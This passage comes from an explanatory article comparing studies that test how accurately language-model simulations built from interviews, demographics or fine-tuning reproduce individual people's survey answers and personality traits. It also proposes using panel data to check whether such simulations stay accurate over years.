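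The choice of measure makes the two studies' results look further apart than they are. For personality, Park and colleagues mainly report whether a simulation reproduces the pattern of one person's five trait scores. Simulations based on interviews reached a correlation of 0.83 on this measure, but those based on demographics reached 0.73, because many people have broadly similar patterns. When the researchers compared people with one another, the correlation for interview simulations was 0.56 on the personality traits and only 0.11 in the economic games.

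Measurement doesn't explain the whole difference. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' combined simulations had a correlation of 0.64 across people, compared with the Columbia average of 0.197. Park and colleagues used a type of correlation that estimates the leanings behind the answer categories. It usually gives higher values, but probably not three times as high.

The use of newer models doesn't seem to explain much either. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a model trained to predict human behaviour, but got their highest correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. In Park and colleagues' work, the normalised accuracy of interview simulations was 85% with GPT-4o and is now 87% with Claude Opus 5.5. Giving Opus 5.5 the Columbia questions would be a more direct test, but none of these papers reports doing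 so. The Columbia data are public, so other researchers could do this without recruiting anyone.

Fine-tuning produced opposite results in the two studies. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when it had a person's interviews and survey answers. A version trained with only demographic facts reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on having detailed information about the person. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers and then tested it on the new questions. Ahn and colleagues found that this model captured less than half as much of the question-specific differences as the original. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers, but the extra variety didn't match the right individuals.

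If hundreds of people have already answered a question, fine-tuning can teach a model how answers to it relate to the rest of a person's record. It may not help Maya much with a decision that is unusual or particular to her life.

### Longer than a month

Participants in Park and colleagues' study answered again after two weeks, and those in Twin-2K-500 after about four. These gaps are long enough to measure inconsistency but too short to show whether a simulation still represents someone after a year. Since most survey answers don't change in a lasting way, an old simulation could keep a high average score while missing the few changes that mattered to the person.

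Panel surveys could provide a better test because they follow the same people for years. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that published work lacks simulations built from the kind of panel data that market research firms already hold. Researchers could build a simulation from a person's answers in the first few years, then compare its predictions with the person's later answers. They should report accuracy separately for answers that changed, and compare the simulation with a simple rule that repeats the person's last answer.

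Park and colleagues, who recorded their interviews in the summer of 2024, could also question their participants again to see how well each simulation still matches the person more than two years later. They could then conduct new interviews to test whether updating the record makes the simulations more accurate, and by how much.
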